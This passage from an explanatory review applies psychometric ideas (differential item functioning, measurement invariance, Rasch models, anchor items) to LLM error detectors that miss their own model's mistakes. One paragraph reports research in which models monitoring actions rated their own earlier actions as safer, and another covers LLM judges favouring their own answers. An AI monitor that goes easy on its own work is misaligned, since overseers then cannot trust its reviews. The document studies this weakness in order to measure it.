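p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁)] × √[p₂(1 − p₂)].

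The first part is the overlap expected by chance if the errors are independent. The second is the additional overlap because the errors tend to occur on the same claims.

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, the second model would miss 20% of the first one's errors. With a correlation of 0.36, the average for pairs within a family in one of the study's analyses, it would miss 49%. With 0.26, the average for pairs from different families, it would miss 41%. But a model from another family that accepts 25% of false claims would miss 48%, nearly as many as the more accurate model from the same family.

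The study found similar results across 15 open models from five families, using probes to read the models' judgments. With one type of probe, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when the models came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another type, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so picking a detector from another family is no substitute for measuring how well the pair works.

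This family effect is smaller than Lu and colleagues' results imply, but the tasks differ. In Gorbett and colleagues' study, the models judged fixed claims rather than each other's answers. A detector that reads a full solution from a model in its own family may also be swayed by the reasoning or wording. Gorbett and colleagues acknowledge that errors may be more strongly correlated when one model judges another's output.

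### The same error in a different place

A model may also overlook an error because of where it appears in a conversation. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) inserted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. In one example, the inserted answer to 1 + 1 was 3. The model corrected this answer when it was in the user's message, but not when it was in the model's own reply.

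Tsui calls this the self-correction blind spot and defines it as:

1 − (share corrected in the model's reply / share corrected in the user's message).

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is in the user's message but only 28% of the time when the error is in its own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80 = 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open non-reasoning models. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, so the models often could have corrected the error but did not.

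Tsui attributes this result to the text's role in the conversation rather than to its authorship, because the inserted error is identical in both conditions and the model did not necessarily write it. The result is therefore different from the own-model effect. A detector that gets the answer in a fresh prompt, as in *Verification Mirage*, avoids the effect of role but can still miss more of its own model's errors.

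Tsui also tested natural errors that models had left uncorrected. When these errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Presenting errors in a fresh prompt therefore helps models catch some, but they still miss most of those they can't recognise or don't check for.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found a similar position effect in models that monitored actions. The models rated an action as safer and more correct when it appeared in their own earlier turn than when a user presented it. Telling the model that it had taken the action made little difference. A company that has a model review its own work within the same conversation may therefore get worse results than a benchmark with fresh prompts predicts.

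### Shared mistakes, style or leniency?

Many studies report that LLM judges, which score answers or choose the better of two, tend to favour their own answers ("self-preference"). Some of this preference is justified, because a strong model's answers may be better. Even when a judge picks its own answer over a better one, it may be bad at judging that question rather than biased towards itself.

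Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They took cases where a judge had to choose between its own inferior answer and a better one, and replaced the judge's answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. If the judge is just as likely to choose the substitute, its original choice had nothing to do with authorship.

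On average, this comparison accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama-3.2-3B gave its own wrong answers an average 31% chance of being better and other models' wrong answers about 36%. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 showed a larger effect in the same direction when judging news summaries, favouring other models' inferior summaries over their own by 18 to 23 points.

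Some self-preference remained, mainly among larger Qwen models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own wrong answers by 19 points more than the substitutes, and seven of the eleven models tested still showed a significant preference. These results are compatible with *Verification Mirage*, which already adjusts its odds ratios for general leniency and the difficulty of the errors. Both studies imply that some models favour their own errors, but that models usually accept their own errors for other reasons.

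The researchers also repeated their analysis using only substitutes that reached the same wrong answer as the judge's response. A shared false belief should make both responses equally convincing, so any remaining preference would have to come from something else, such as the reasoning or wording. The results were consistent with the main analysis but less precise. Shared mistakes are therefore probably not the whole explanation.

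Another possible explanation is that the judge recognizes the style. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) identifies the style of the text and the judge's post-training data as two influences on self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues tried to remove style altogether. Ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then scored one another's selections on a seven-point scale without being told which model had made each selection.

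Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models' selections, but nearly all the judges rated Kimi's selections highly. After the researchers adjusted for quality and the judges' severity, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. On originality, models scored their own selections 0.13 points lower. The models had not written any of the text, so the judges had no writing style to recognise, and the task had no right answer, so there was no factual mistake to share. Either could explain the lack of self-preference.

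Telling a judge that a selection was its own, whether or not this was true, raised the scores by between 0.29 and 0.57 points compared with saying that another model had made it, but explicit labels had only a weak effect in *Self-Attribution Bias*. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), where models ranked answers to medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing which model wrote each answer slightly reduced this preference. Hiding authorship is a sensible precaution, but it won't remove an effect that comes from the answer itself.

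The case for shared knowledge gaps is stronger for factual errors that a model makes repeatedly. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models each question 16 times and separated errors that appeared in all 16 answers from those that varied. When a model judged its own answers, its AUROC was 0.09 to 0.15 lower for the repeated errors. A knowledge gap would explain this, because the model would have the same false belief each time it answers and again when it checks.

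Those repeated errors were often specific to one model. Llama-3.1-70B made the same error every time on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B always gave the same wrong answer. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 60% and 87% agreement on multiple-choice tests, where the models had just a few options and only questions that both got wrong were counted. Tan and colleagues counted every question on which Qwen repeated an error, including those that Llama got right, and the models wrote their own answers. A different model may therefore be able to catch many of the errors that a model misses in its own work.

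There is less reason to expect a different model to do better on planted errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of work. The F1 scores of a top-tier model from another developer and the original model reviewing in a fresh session did not differ significantly. The planted errors did not necessarily come from gaps in the original model's knowledge, so this test could easily miss a disadvantage that the model would have in detecting errors it made itself.

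The two reviewers still found partly different errors. Together, one review by each found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the outside model, so the improvement may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one.

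## What does test theory mean by bias, and what counts as bias here?

Some models accept their own errors more readily than equally difficult errors by other models. Whether this biases a benchmark depends on what people use the scores for. Psychometrics, the study of measuring abilities and traits with tests, has precise terms for this problem. Psychologists developed them for people taking exams and job tests, so the terms need some adapting to fit detectors.

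### Validity and what threatens it

Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of the meaning of a score and the actions people base on it, not of the test itself. The same score can therefore support one conclusion but not another. For example, a detection rate from ReaLMistake may show how well a detector catches GPT-4-0613's mistakes but poorly predict how well it will catch a newer model's.

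The construct is the ability that the testers want to measure. Construct under-representation, one of the two main threats to validity that Messick describes, means that the test leaves out important parts of the construct. A benchmark built only from a weak generator's errors has this fault if people use it to measure error detection in general, because it contains few of the coherent mistakes that stronger models make.

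The other threat is construct-irrelevant variance, meaning differences in scores caused by something other than the construct. One source is a response set, a habit of answering in a certain way whatever the question. Llama 2 70B's tendency to flag most answers in ReaLMistake, for example, inflated its F1.

Messick's main example from human testing is a test of subject knowledge whose questions are hard to read. Poor readers and people with limited English score lower than their knowledge warrants, which he calls construct-irrelevant difficulty. Construct-irrelevant easiness is the reverse, as when some people taking a reading test already know the passage.

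### Equal ability, unequal chances

Suppose native English speakers and English learners take a science test. Among the native speakers, 20% have low scientific knowledge, 40% medium and 40% high. Among the learners, the shares are 40%, 40% and 20%. The table gives invented success rates on three questions.

| Question | Native speakers (low, medium, high) | Learners (low, medium, high) | All native speakers | All learners |
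|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 30%, 60%, 90% | 30%, 60%, 90% | 66% | 54% |
| Hard | 5%, 20%, 50% | 5%, 20%, 50% | 29% | 20% |
| Wordy | 30%, 60%, 90% | 20%, 45%, 75% | 66% | 41% |

Native speakers do better on the plain question by 12 points, but only because more of them know a lot of science. Psychometricians call this kind of gap impact. At each level of knowledge, the two groups do equally well. Everyone does worse on the hard question, but the two groups again do equally well at each level. Only the wordy question shows differential item functioning (DIF), because learners do worse on it than native speakers who know as much science as they do.

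The formal definition comes from work by Gideon Mellenbergh in 1989 and William Meredith in 1993, whose place in the field's history Thissen describes in *A Selective Intellectual History of Differential Item Functioning Analysis*. Meredith defined measurement invariance as

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w) for all x, w and v,

where x is the response, w is the ability, v is the group and F is the distribution of responses. Once we know a person's ability, in other words, knowing their group does not help us predict their response. If the only possible results are right and wrong, the condition reduces to

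P(right | ability, group) = P(right | ability).

An item has DIF when this equality fails. The wordy question has DIF because, at the medium level of knowledge, native speakers have a 60% chance of getting it right and learners have a 45% chance.

The definition doesn't specify why the chances differ. Researchers used to call such differences "item bias", and the psychometrician Zumbo explains that the newer term, DIF, let them report a difference without passing judgment on it. Zumbo keeps "item bias" for differences caused by a feature of the item that is irrelevant to the ability "and hence the test purpose". Researchers can find DIF through statistical analysis, but to decide whether it is bias they must also argue from what the test is for.

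The definition also depends on what w stands for. If the testers wanted to measure scientific knowledge and reading skill together, they would compare learners with native speakers who matched them in both. The wordy question might then show no DIF.

Predictive bias concerns what people infer from the total score. *On the Assessment of Predictive Bias in Selection Systems With Multiple Predictors* describes it as whether people from different groups with the same scores later perform at comparable levels. If learners who score 60 on the science test later do better in a science degree than native speakers who score 60, the score underpredicts the learners' performance.

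The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the main professional rules for testing in the United States, treat bias as a question of both validity and fairness. Three associations of educational researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists publish them jointly. According to Buros's summary of the 2014 edition, the fairness chapter combines three earlier chapters and changed more than any other part of the book. Its central principle is that fairness is "a fundamental validity issue" at every stage of developing and using a test. Two of the associations, AERA and NCME, have been inviting comments on a revision.

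### Detectors as the examinees

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, represents every AI evaluation as a table with one row per subject and one column per item. It calls the choice of subject the key design decision. In error detection, the subject can be either the detector or the generator, because each judgment involves both.

When researchers rank detectors, the detectors are the examinees and the generators' answers are the items. A detector succeeds on an item when it flags a wrong answer or passes a correct one. Its group depends on whether it is the same model as the generator, a related model or an unrelated one.

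Kinship differs from the groups in human testing because it is a relation between a detector and the model that produced the item. Someone learning English is a learner on every question, but a detector's kinship can change from one item to the next. Researchers can therefore compare the same detector on items from related and unrelated models, provided they allow for differences in item difficulty.

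Ability also needs two parts here. Two detectors may be equally good at telling wrong answers from correct ones, yet one may flag answers more readily. If w covers both skill and leniency, a wrong answer has no DIF when

P(flagged | skill, leniency, kinship) = P(flagged | skill, leniency).

The own-model effect breaks this equality, so it is DIF. *Verification Mirage* estimated it for its six models with odds ratios. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger generators' errors are harder to catch. Those errors resemble the hard science question, which lowers everyone's success rate, so this finding is not DIF in this sense.

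An invented example shows how the own-model effect can change a ranking. Detectors A and B each catch 70% of the errors made by other models and 50% of those made by their own model. A benchmark contains 100 errors, of which A's model made 60, B's model made 20 and an unrelated model made 20.

| Errors caught | By A's model (60) | By B's model (20) | By the unrelated model (20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
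| Detector A | 30 | 14 | 14 | 58 |
| Detector B | 42 | 10 | 14 | 66 |

B leads by eight points although the detectors are equally capable. If the two models' shares were swapped, A would lead by eight. *FLAWS* has a similar imbalance between Gemini's errors and GPT-5's.

The own-model effect can help a detector on correct answers. In *Verification Mirage*, kinship lowered accuracy on wrong answers by 17.6 points and raised it on correct answers by 10.5 points. Messick's terms for these effects are irrelevant difficulty and irrelevant easiness. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on the two groups, so it would fall by only about 3.5 points (½ × (17.6 − 10.5)). A benchmark that reported only balanced accuracy would hide most of the effect on error detection.

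### Detectors as the measuring instrument

People also use detectors as instruments to measure generators. A leaderboard may use an LLM judge to count each model's mistakes, or a company may use a detector to monitor its chatbot's error rate. Measurement invariance then requires that the detector be equally likely to flag a wrong answer whichever model wrote it, and likewise for correct answers.

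Suppose models X and Y each answer 1,000 questions and get 200 wrong. A detector catches 80% of X's errors but only 50% of Y's, with a 5% false alarm rate for both.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 160 | 100 |
| Correct answers flagged | 40 | 40 |
| Total flagged | 200 | 140 |
| Apparent accuracy | 80% | 86% |
| True accuracy | 80% | 80% |

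Y appears six points more accurate because the detector misses more of its errors. X's apparent accuracy is correct only because the detector's 40 missed errors happen to cancel out its 40 false alarms.

If e is the true error rate, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate, the share of answers flagged is

q = eD + (1 − e)F.

Anyone who knows D and F can work backwards to the true error rate:

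e = (q − F) / (D − F).

For X this gives (20% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 20%, and for Y it gives (14% − 5%) / (50% − 5%) = 20%, so the difference disappears. But the correction requires a separate detection rate for each generator. Using the average of 65% for both would give estimated error rates of 25% for X and 15% for Y, which would widen the false gap from six points to ten.

Differences in generator strength do cause bias in this setting, whatever the detector. In the earlier example, a detector caught 68% of the errors of a weak model that was wrong half the time, and 17% of the errors of a strong model that was wrong a tenth of the time. With no false alarms, it would flag 34% of the weak model's answers and 1.7% of the strong model's. The weak model would appear to make 20 times as many errors as the strong one, when it actually makes five times as many. In a ranking of detectors, the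 same difference in detection rates would be ordinary item difficulty.

Unequal false alarm rates have a similar effect. In tests by Pandit and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro raised about twice as many false alarms on GPT-5's work as on its own. A comparison of the two models based on Gemini's verdicts would wrongly count about eight more errors per 100 correct steps for GPT-5 than for Gemini.

### When the own-model effect is bias

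Messick notes that reading ability and subject knowledge are both relevant if a science test serves only to predict performance in something that requires both. Wordy questions would distort a measure of scientific knowledge but could improve a prediction of how students will do in a course with a lot of reading. *Differential Item Functioning and Differential Test Functioning (DIF & DTF)* makes a similar distinction. Items should work the same way regardless of irrelevant traits such as gender, but we expect arithmetic questions to be easier for people with calculators.

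The own-model effect counts as bias when a benchmark is used to rank detectors by their general ability to find errors. In the example above, B's lead over A came from the mix of generators the testers happened to choose.

A detector's lower score on its own model's errors is not bias if the detector will be used to check that model. Suppose a company plans to use detector A to check answers from A's own model. If A catches only 50% of the errors in those answers, the company needs to know that, whether the cause is a shared gap in knowledge, a familiar style or something else. Removing the effect from the score would hide a weakness that the company will encounter in use.

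Leaving out every answer by a detector's own model can therefore make the comparison of general ability fair but bias predictions about that model's answers. If the benchmark contained only errors by unrelated models, A and B would both score 70%. But on answers by A's model, A would catch 50% of the errors and B would catch 70%. The same score would predict different performance depending on whether the detector is related to the model it checks, which is predictive bias. For a company that wants to check A's model, the benchmark would also under-represent the construct because it would contain none of that model's errors.

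Statistical adjustment involves the same choice. An analyst could estimate how much kinship lowered A's score and add the points back. The adjusted score might be better for a general ranking, but it would no longer be the share of errors that A catches. Messick similarly says that adjusting scores for groups of people distorts the meaning of the construct as the test originally measured it.

A detector's blind spot for its own model's errors is arguably a real lack of ability, so even a general ranking can reasonably count it, but the ranking's makers must then specify how much it counts. If A's model writes 60% of the answers that detectors will check in practice, and B's model and the unrelated model write 20% each, then 58% and 66% are the right detection rates to expect. These estimates apply only to that mixture and will change when people start using different generators. A benchmark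 that uses whichever models its makers had at hand can't justify its mixture by how often each model is used in practice.

Unequal detection distorts a comparison of generators, whatever its cause. A detector can miss more errors from its own model or from a stronger model, and in either case that model looks more accurate than it is. The comparison is meant to measure how often each generator is wrong, and neither effect is part of that.

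If bias depends on use, a developer whose detector misses its own model's errors could excuse the flaw by saying that the detector is only for checking other companies' models. Messick calls the question of what is irrelevant "a tricky and contentious issue". Skill in communicating mathematical ideas, for example, may be irrelevant to mathematical knowledge but is part of the broader construct of "mathematical power" in American teaching standards. He judges each interpretation by the strength of the evidence and arguments for it. The developer's restriction would be legitimate if customers used the detector only on other companies' models, but the score would then not show how well the detector checks the developer's own model, and the developer could not use it to sell the detector for that purpose.

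### Do these ideas apply to models at all?

Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) note in *Large language model psychometrics* that researchers mostly discuss DIF and measurement invariance in connection with using language models to test people. Applying these ideas to detectors raises several objections.

An unfair comparison of detectors can harm people, even though the detectors themselves can't lose university places or jobs as people can after an unfair exam. The fairness chapter of the *Standards* covers the protection of test users as well as test takers, and the users here are people. A hospital may buy the worse of two detectors because of a distorted ranking, and a developer may lose customers. ETS, the American testing organisation where Messick worked, recommends that test developers define fairness in terms of validity, and that definition applies even when no examinee is harmed. Some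 fairness practices do lose their purpose when the examinees are detectors. Employers have adjusted scores within groups to give minority applicants better access to jobs, but there is no reason to raise a detector's rank because it was disadvantaged.

Another objection is that models are not a sample from a population. Psychometricians usually test some learners of English to find out about learners in general, but researchers pick detectors that are popular or available, and many are derived from one another. This does limit what a study can show. The own-model effects in *Verification Mirage* varied widely across just six models, so they are a poor basis for predicting the effect in a seventh.

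Meredith's equation, however, doesn't require a random sample of examinees. Researchers can establish whether one detector favours its own model's errors by testing it on many questions. The uncertainty then comes from the choice of questions and the randomness in the model's output. Testing the same models under more conditions doesn't make them representative of other models. *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, a 2026 doctoral thesis, treats prompt formats as the groups in a DIF analysis. It covers 6,005 formats but only five models, so its results can be precise for those five while providing little information about others.

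The hardest objection to answer is that error detection may consist of several abilities, such as noticing slips in arithmetic, remembering dates and reading medical images, which would leave no single ability to hold equal. Suppose two detectors catch the same share of errors overall, but one is weak in law and the other in chemistry. The model that is weak in law will tend to make legal mistakes when it answers and miss them when it checks. This looks like an own-model effect, but an unrelated detector with the same weakness might miss those mistakes too.

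The w in Meredith's equation can stand for several abilities, so researchers could compare detectors that are equally good at law. But the more abilities they include, the less DIF may remain. If w included every gap in a detector's knowledge, any part of the own-model effect that came from shared gaps would vanish by definition. How much to include again depends on how the construct is defined, which no statistical test can settle.

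A more modest definition of ability avoids part of the difficulty. Ye and colleagues define a construct in a language model as a systematic pattern in its responses, without claiming that a psychological state lies behind it. On this view, two detectors are equal in ability if they have the same detection and false alarm rates on a shared set of answers from unrelated models. Different detectors might match on another set, so researchers would have to check that their conclusions held for more than one set.

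Even these patterns may be unstable. Ye and colleagues warn that sensitivity to prompts makes it harder to assume that a trait is stable, and detection rates in ReaLMistake depended on the wording of the prompt. According to the thesis, changing the prompt can alter both the difficulty of a task and the model's capability, which a person's group membership does not normally do. One solution is to treat each combination of model and prompt as a separate examinee, much as Stanford AIMS Lab treats an AI agent as a model together with the software that runs it. The result then applies only to that combination.

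Comparing generators requires matching answers on whether they are wrong, which annotators can check directly for many questions. This avoids the problem of matching on a hidden ability.

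## How can bias be separated from difficulty?

To measure the own-model effect, researchers have to account for the detector's ability and the difficulty of the errors. Psychometricians have developed several ways to do this when looking for differential item functioning (DIF) in tests taken by people.

### Why one generator is not enough

These methods mostly work with log-odds. If a detector catches an error with probability p, its log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). This is 0 when p is 50%, about 1 when p is 73% and about 2 when p is 88%. A simple model of error detection is:

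log-odds of catching an error = ability − difficulty − g × kin

Kin equals 1 if the detector's own model wrote the answer and 0 if an unrelated model did, so g is the size of the own-model effect. Ability here includes both skill and readiness to flag answers, since either raises the detection rate.

Suppose detector A has an ability of 1.2, detector B has an ability of 0.8, g is 1 and all the errors have a difficulty of 0. The table shows how many errors each detector catches.

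| | Errors by A's model | Errors by an unrelated model |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 55% (log-odds 0.2) | 77% (log-odds 1.2) |
| Detector B | 69% (log-odds 0.8) | 69% (log-odds 0.8) |

A is the better detector, but a benchmark made only from its own model's errors would rank it below B. The same results could be explained equally well by A having an ability of 0.2 with no own-model effect. Collecting more errors from A's model would make the 55% and 69% more precise, but it wouldn't help distinguish between these explanations.

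Adding the unrelated model's errors solves the problem. A's log-odds of catching an error are 0.4 higher than B's on these errors and 0.6 lower on errors by A's model. The second gap minus the first is −1, which is −g. The detectors' abilities cancel out because each detector appears in both columns, and difficulty cancels out because both detectors judge the same errors. If the unrelated model's errors had a difficulty of 0.5, A and B would catch 67% and 57% of them, and the gap in log-odds would still be 0.4.

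A crossed design provides the same comparison when both detectors' models also act as generators. Each detector then has one result that g lowers, so the double difference is twice as large:

(A on A's errors + B on B's errors) − (A on B's errors + B on A's errors) = −2g

All four terms are log-odds. If the two models have own-model effects of different sizes, this calculation gives only their sum. Adding a third model in both roles allows separate estimates of each effect. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) does this for three LLM judges that scored texts by one another's model families. It uses the six pairings of a judge with another family's text to predict how each judge would score its own family's text. The gap between the actual score and the prediction is the own-family preference.

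### Estimating the effect for GPT-4 and Llama 2

In ReaLMistake, GPT-4-0613 and Llama 2 70B judged both their own answers and each other's. Kamoi and colleagues did not estimate an own-model effect, but their published detection rates are enough to calculate one.

When the task was to write maths problems, GPT-4 caught 48.0% of its own errors and 81.2% of Llama 2's. Llama 2 caught 72.9% of its own errors and 75.3% of GPT-4's. In log-odds, the double difference is

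(−0.08 + 0.99) − (1.46 + 1.11) ≈ −1.7,

so g is about 0.83. An effect of this size multiplies the odds of accepting an error by 2.3. The same calculation gives 0.79 for claim-checking and 1.66 for deciding whether questions are answerable.

Before trusting these estimates, we need to know how often the detectors flagged correct answers. The paper reports precision instead of false alarm rates, but it also gives the share of answers that were wrong. If e is that share, D the detection rate and P the precision, the false alarm rate is:

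F = D × e / (1 − e) × (1 − P) / P

For example, 62.1% of GPT-4's maths answers were wrong, and Llama 2 judged them with a detection rate of 75.3% and a precision of 73.0%. Its false alarm rate was therefore 0.753 × (0.621 / 0.379) × (0.270 / 0.730), or about 46%. The table gives the results for all three tasks. The false alarm rates are approximate because the published figures are averages over four prompts.

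| Task | Who wrote the answers | GPT-4: detection rate | GPT-4: false alarm rate | Llama 2: detection rate | Llama 2: false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing maths problems | GPT-4 | 48.0% | 5% | 75.3% | 46% |
| Writing maths problems | Llama 2 | 81.2% | 8% | 72.9% | 38% |
| Checking claims | GPT-4 | 6.8% | 0% | 83.2% | 85% |
| Checking claims | Llama 2 | 25.8% | 18% | 82.9% | 74% |
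| Judging answerability | GPT-4 | 11.5% | 5% | 79.3% | 69% |
| Judging answerability | Llama 2 | 45.2% | 6% | 46.7% | 59% |

Llama 2 flagged correct answers to the claim-checking task about as often as wrong ones. A detector that flags at random catches the same share of hard errors as of easy ones. This undermines the estimate, because the formula assumes that harder errors lower both detectors' log-odds by the same amount.

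Suppose there is no own-model effect, and GPT-4's detection rate on the maths task rises from 48% to 81% only because Llama 2's errors are easier to detect. If the other detector flags 75% of all answers at random, the formula still gives a g of 0.77. Llama 2 did better than random flagging on the maths task, but not on claim-checking, where its detection rate hardly changed between generators.

The estimate for answerability is the largest and the least reliable. Llama 2 flagged 47% of its own wrong answers and 59% of its own correct ones, which is worse than guessing. It flagged its own answers, right or wrong, less often than GPT-4's. The drop in its detection rate, from 79% of GPT-4's wrong answers to 47% of its own, accounts for nearly half of the estimated effect, but Llama 2 could barely tell wrong answers from correct ones in either set.

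The other detectors in ReaLMistake provide a check, but the result depends on which one we use to judge how hard the errors are. Claude 3 Opus, which has no known tie to either generator, caught 35.9% of GPT-4's maths errors and 72.7% of Llama 2's, a gap of 1.56 in log-odds. GPT-4's gap is almost the same, at 1.54, so a comparison with Claude shows no own-model effect for GPT-4 on this task. But Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro caught 41.7% and 46.9%, and a comparison with Gemini shows an effect of about 1.3.

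The other two tasks give better evidence of an effect. GPT-4 detected Llama 2's errors at nearly four times the rate it detected its own, whereas Claude and Gemini both detected Llama 2's errors at a lower rate than GPT-4's. A difference in difficulty that affected every detector equally could not cause this. However, Claude was also less likely to flag Llama 2's answers in general. On claim-checking, it flagged about 18% of GPT-4's correct answers but only 1% of Llama 2's. The ReaLMistake results are therefore compatible with an own-model effect in GPT-4 but don't reliably show its size.

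### Comparing detectors of equal ability

The Mantel-Haenszel method, which statisticians developed in 1959 for studies of disease, compares groups without a full model of ability and difficulty. Applied to detectors, it has four steps:

1. Measure each detector's ability on errors by unrelated models.
2. Divide the detectors into strata of similar ability.
3. In each stratum, compare how often same-family and other-family detectors catch the errors being tested.
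4. Combine the comparisons into one odds ratio.

In this invented example, each group in each stratum makes 100 judgments of one generator's errors.

| Stratum | Other-family detectors | Same-family detectors | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker detectors | 40 caught, 60 missed | 25 caught, 75 missed | 2.00 |
| Stronger detectors | 80 caught, 20 missed | 65 caught, 35 missed | 2.15 |

For each stratum, we multiply the errors caught by other-family detectors by the errors missed by same-family ones, and divide by the total number of judgments. The sum of these results is the top of the fraction. The bottom is the same sum with "caught" and "missed" swapped:

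(40 × 75 / 200 + 80 × 35 / 200) / (60 × 25 / 200 + 20 × 65 / 200) = 29 / 14 = 2.07

At equal ability, detectors from other families have about twice the odds of catching an error (an odds ratio of 2.07). The natural logarithm of this ratio, 0.73, corresponds to g in the earlier model, but here it measures an own-family effect. The usual significance test gives a chi-square of 10.0. If the judgments were all independent, chance alone would produce a value this large less than once in 500 tests.

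*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) gives the ETS guidelines for the size of such effects. An odds ratio below 1.5 is negligible, one between 1.5 and 2 is moderate, and one of 2 or more is large. For effects in the opposite direction, the limits are the reciprocals.

Pooling the strata could hide the effect. Suppose the same-family group made 20 of its judgments with weaker detectors and 180 with stronger ones, at the same detection rates as before. It would catch 5 + 117 = 122 errors out of 200, or 61%, compared with 60% for the other-family group. The overall rates would be nearly equal even though the same-family rate is 15 percentage points lower in each stratum.

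Logistic regression does a similar job without dividing detectors into strata. In the notation of Zeinfeld and colleagues, the formula is:

log-odds of success = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃(R × G)

R is the score on the rest of the test, and G is 1 for the group of interest and 0 for the comparison group. Researchers first fit the formula with R alone, then add G, then add their product. If adding G improves the fit, one group does better at equal ability, and β₂ measures by how much. If adding the product improves the fit further, the size of the difference changes with ability. An own-model effect that was large for weak detectors and small for strong ones would appear in β₃.

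### Testing the methods on students and chatbots

Zeinfeld and colleagues compared both methods on a 22-question chemistry test and a 40-question university entrance exam. They had responses from 931 students on the chemistry test and more than 4,800 people on the exam. They also gave each of six chatbots both tests 20 times, using two chatbots each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

The Mantel-Haenszel method flagged 46 of the 62 questions for differential item functioning (DIF) between people and chatbots, while logistic regression flagged 20. Chemistry experts examined the questions that regression flagged on the chemistry test. Compared with students of equal ability, the chatbots did better on questions that follow formal rules, such as assigning oxidation states, but worse on questions that required reading diagrams, interpreting subtle wording or carrying out long calculations.

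To estimate false positives, the researchers replaced the chatbots with random samples of students 50 times and ran both methods again. Any DIF they found between these samples and other students would be a false positive. They concluded that the Mantel-Haenszel method was too noisy, partly because it falsely flagged some questions in 8–10% of the runs. But its false positive rate across all questions was only about 3%, which is below its 5% significance level. False positives at this rate can't explain why it flagged 46 questions.

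The placebo test also can't measure an important source of false positives, because its random samples consisted of different students, while the 120 chatbot responses came from only six models. If one model makes the same mistake in all 20 runs, the analysis counts a single weakness as 20 independent failures.

The direction of the Mantel-Haenszel results also seems to be wrong. The two analyses give opposite directions for all 20 questions that both methods flagged. For example, 91.8% of students and 47.9% of chatbots answered chemistry question 6 correctly, yet the Mantel-Haenszel results list it as a chatbot advantage. Someone may have reversed the groups in one analysis, in which case the methods disagree much less than the paper suggests.

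### Item response theory and anchor items

Item response theory estimates the examinees' abilities and the items' difficulties together from the full table of results. Its simplest version is the Rasch model:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

The detection formula at the start of this section is a Rasch model with an added term for kinship. To fit it, software tries different abilities and difficulties until the predicted results match the observed ones as closely as possible. Detectors don't all have to judge the same items, as long as their items overlap enough to connect them.

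A two-parameter model multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty by a number for each item, called its discrimination. Items with high discrimination separate strong examinees from weak ones more sharply. A three-parameter model adds a chance of success by guessing. Neither model fully accounts for Llama 2's behaviour in ReaLMistake, because the extra parameters describe items, not detectors. A detector that ignores difficulty needs its own parameter for how strongly it responds to difficulty, and four detection rates are too few to estimate that parameter along with the others.

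Each item has an extra DIF parameter, which makes the item easier or harder for one group. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items* why the data alone can't determine these parameters. In the Rasch case, if we raise one group's ability by 0.5 and make every item 0.5 harder for that group, the predicted results stay the same. This is the one-generator problem again, because when every item may be biased, we can't tell a biased test of an able group from a fair test of a less able one.

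Researchers usually solve this by choosing anchor items that they have good reason to believe are free of differential item functioning (DIF). These items fix the groups' relative abilities, so any remaining difference on the other items is DIF. In a detector benchmark, errors by unrelated models can serve as anchors.

A wrong choice of anchors distorts the result. Suppose the generator assumed to be unrelated in the first example had learned from the outputs of A's model, and A had a kinship effect of 0.5 on that generator's errors too. A's log-odds on those errors would be 0.7 instead of 1.2. The estimated g would then be 0.5, half its true value, and nobody could detect the mistake from these four results.

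If there are no known anchors, software can look for the solution with the fewest DIF items. Chen, Li and colleagues show that this solution is unique when fewer than half of the items are affected. They consider that assumption reasonable for exams, where test developers expect to find a few faulty questions and repair or remove them. It is less safe for a detector benchmark because one generator may have written most of the errors. In *FLAWS*, for instance, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote more than twice as many of the errors in papers' assumptions as GPT-5 did. If Gemini has an own-model effect, the method could treat its low detection rate on its own errors as its normal ability. It would then classify GPT-5's errors as unusually easy for Gemini.

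Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, found that DIF can affect a large share of an AI benchmark when its questions are translated. They gave about 100 language models the same questions in different languages. The questions came from MGSM, which has school maths problems in 11 languages, and Global MMLU, which has general knowledge questions in seven.

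The researchers fitted a Rasch model for each language. They anchored each language to the English scale using the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages. They then tested whether each remaining question was still harder or easier than in English.

| | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of tested questions with DIF | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Range across languages | 34–63% | 21–69% |
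| Average change in difficulty (log-odds) | 1.14 | 1.50 |

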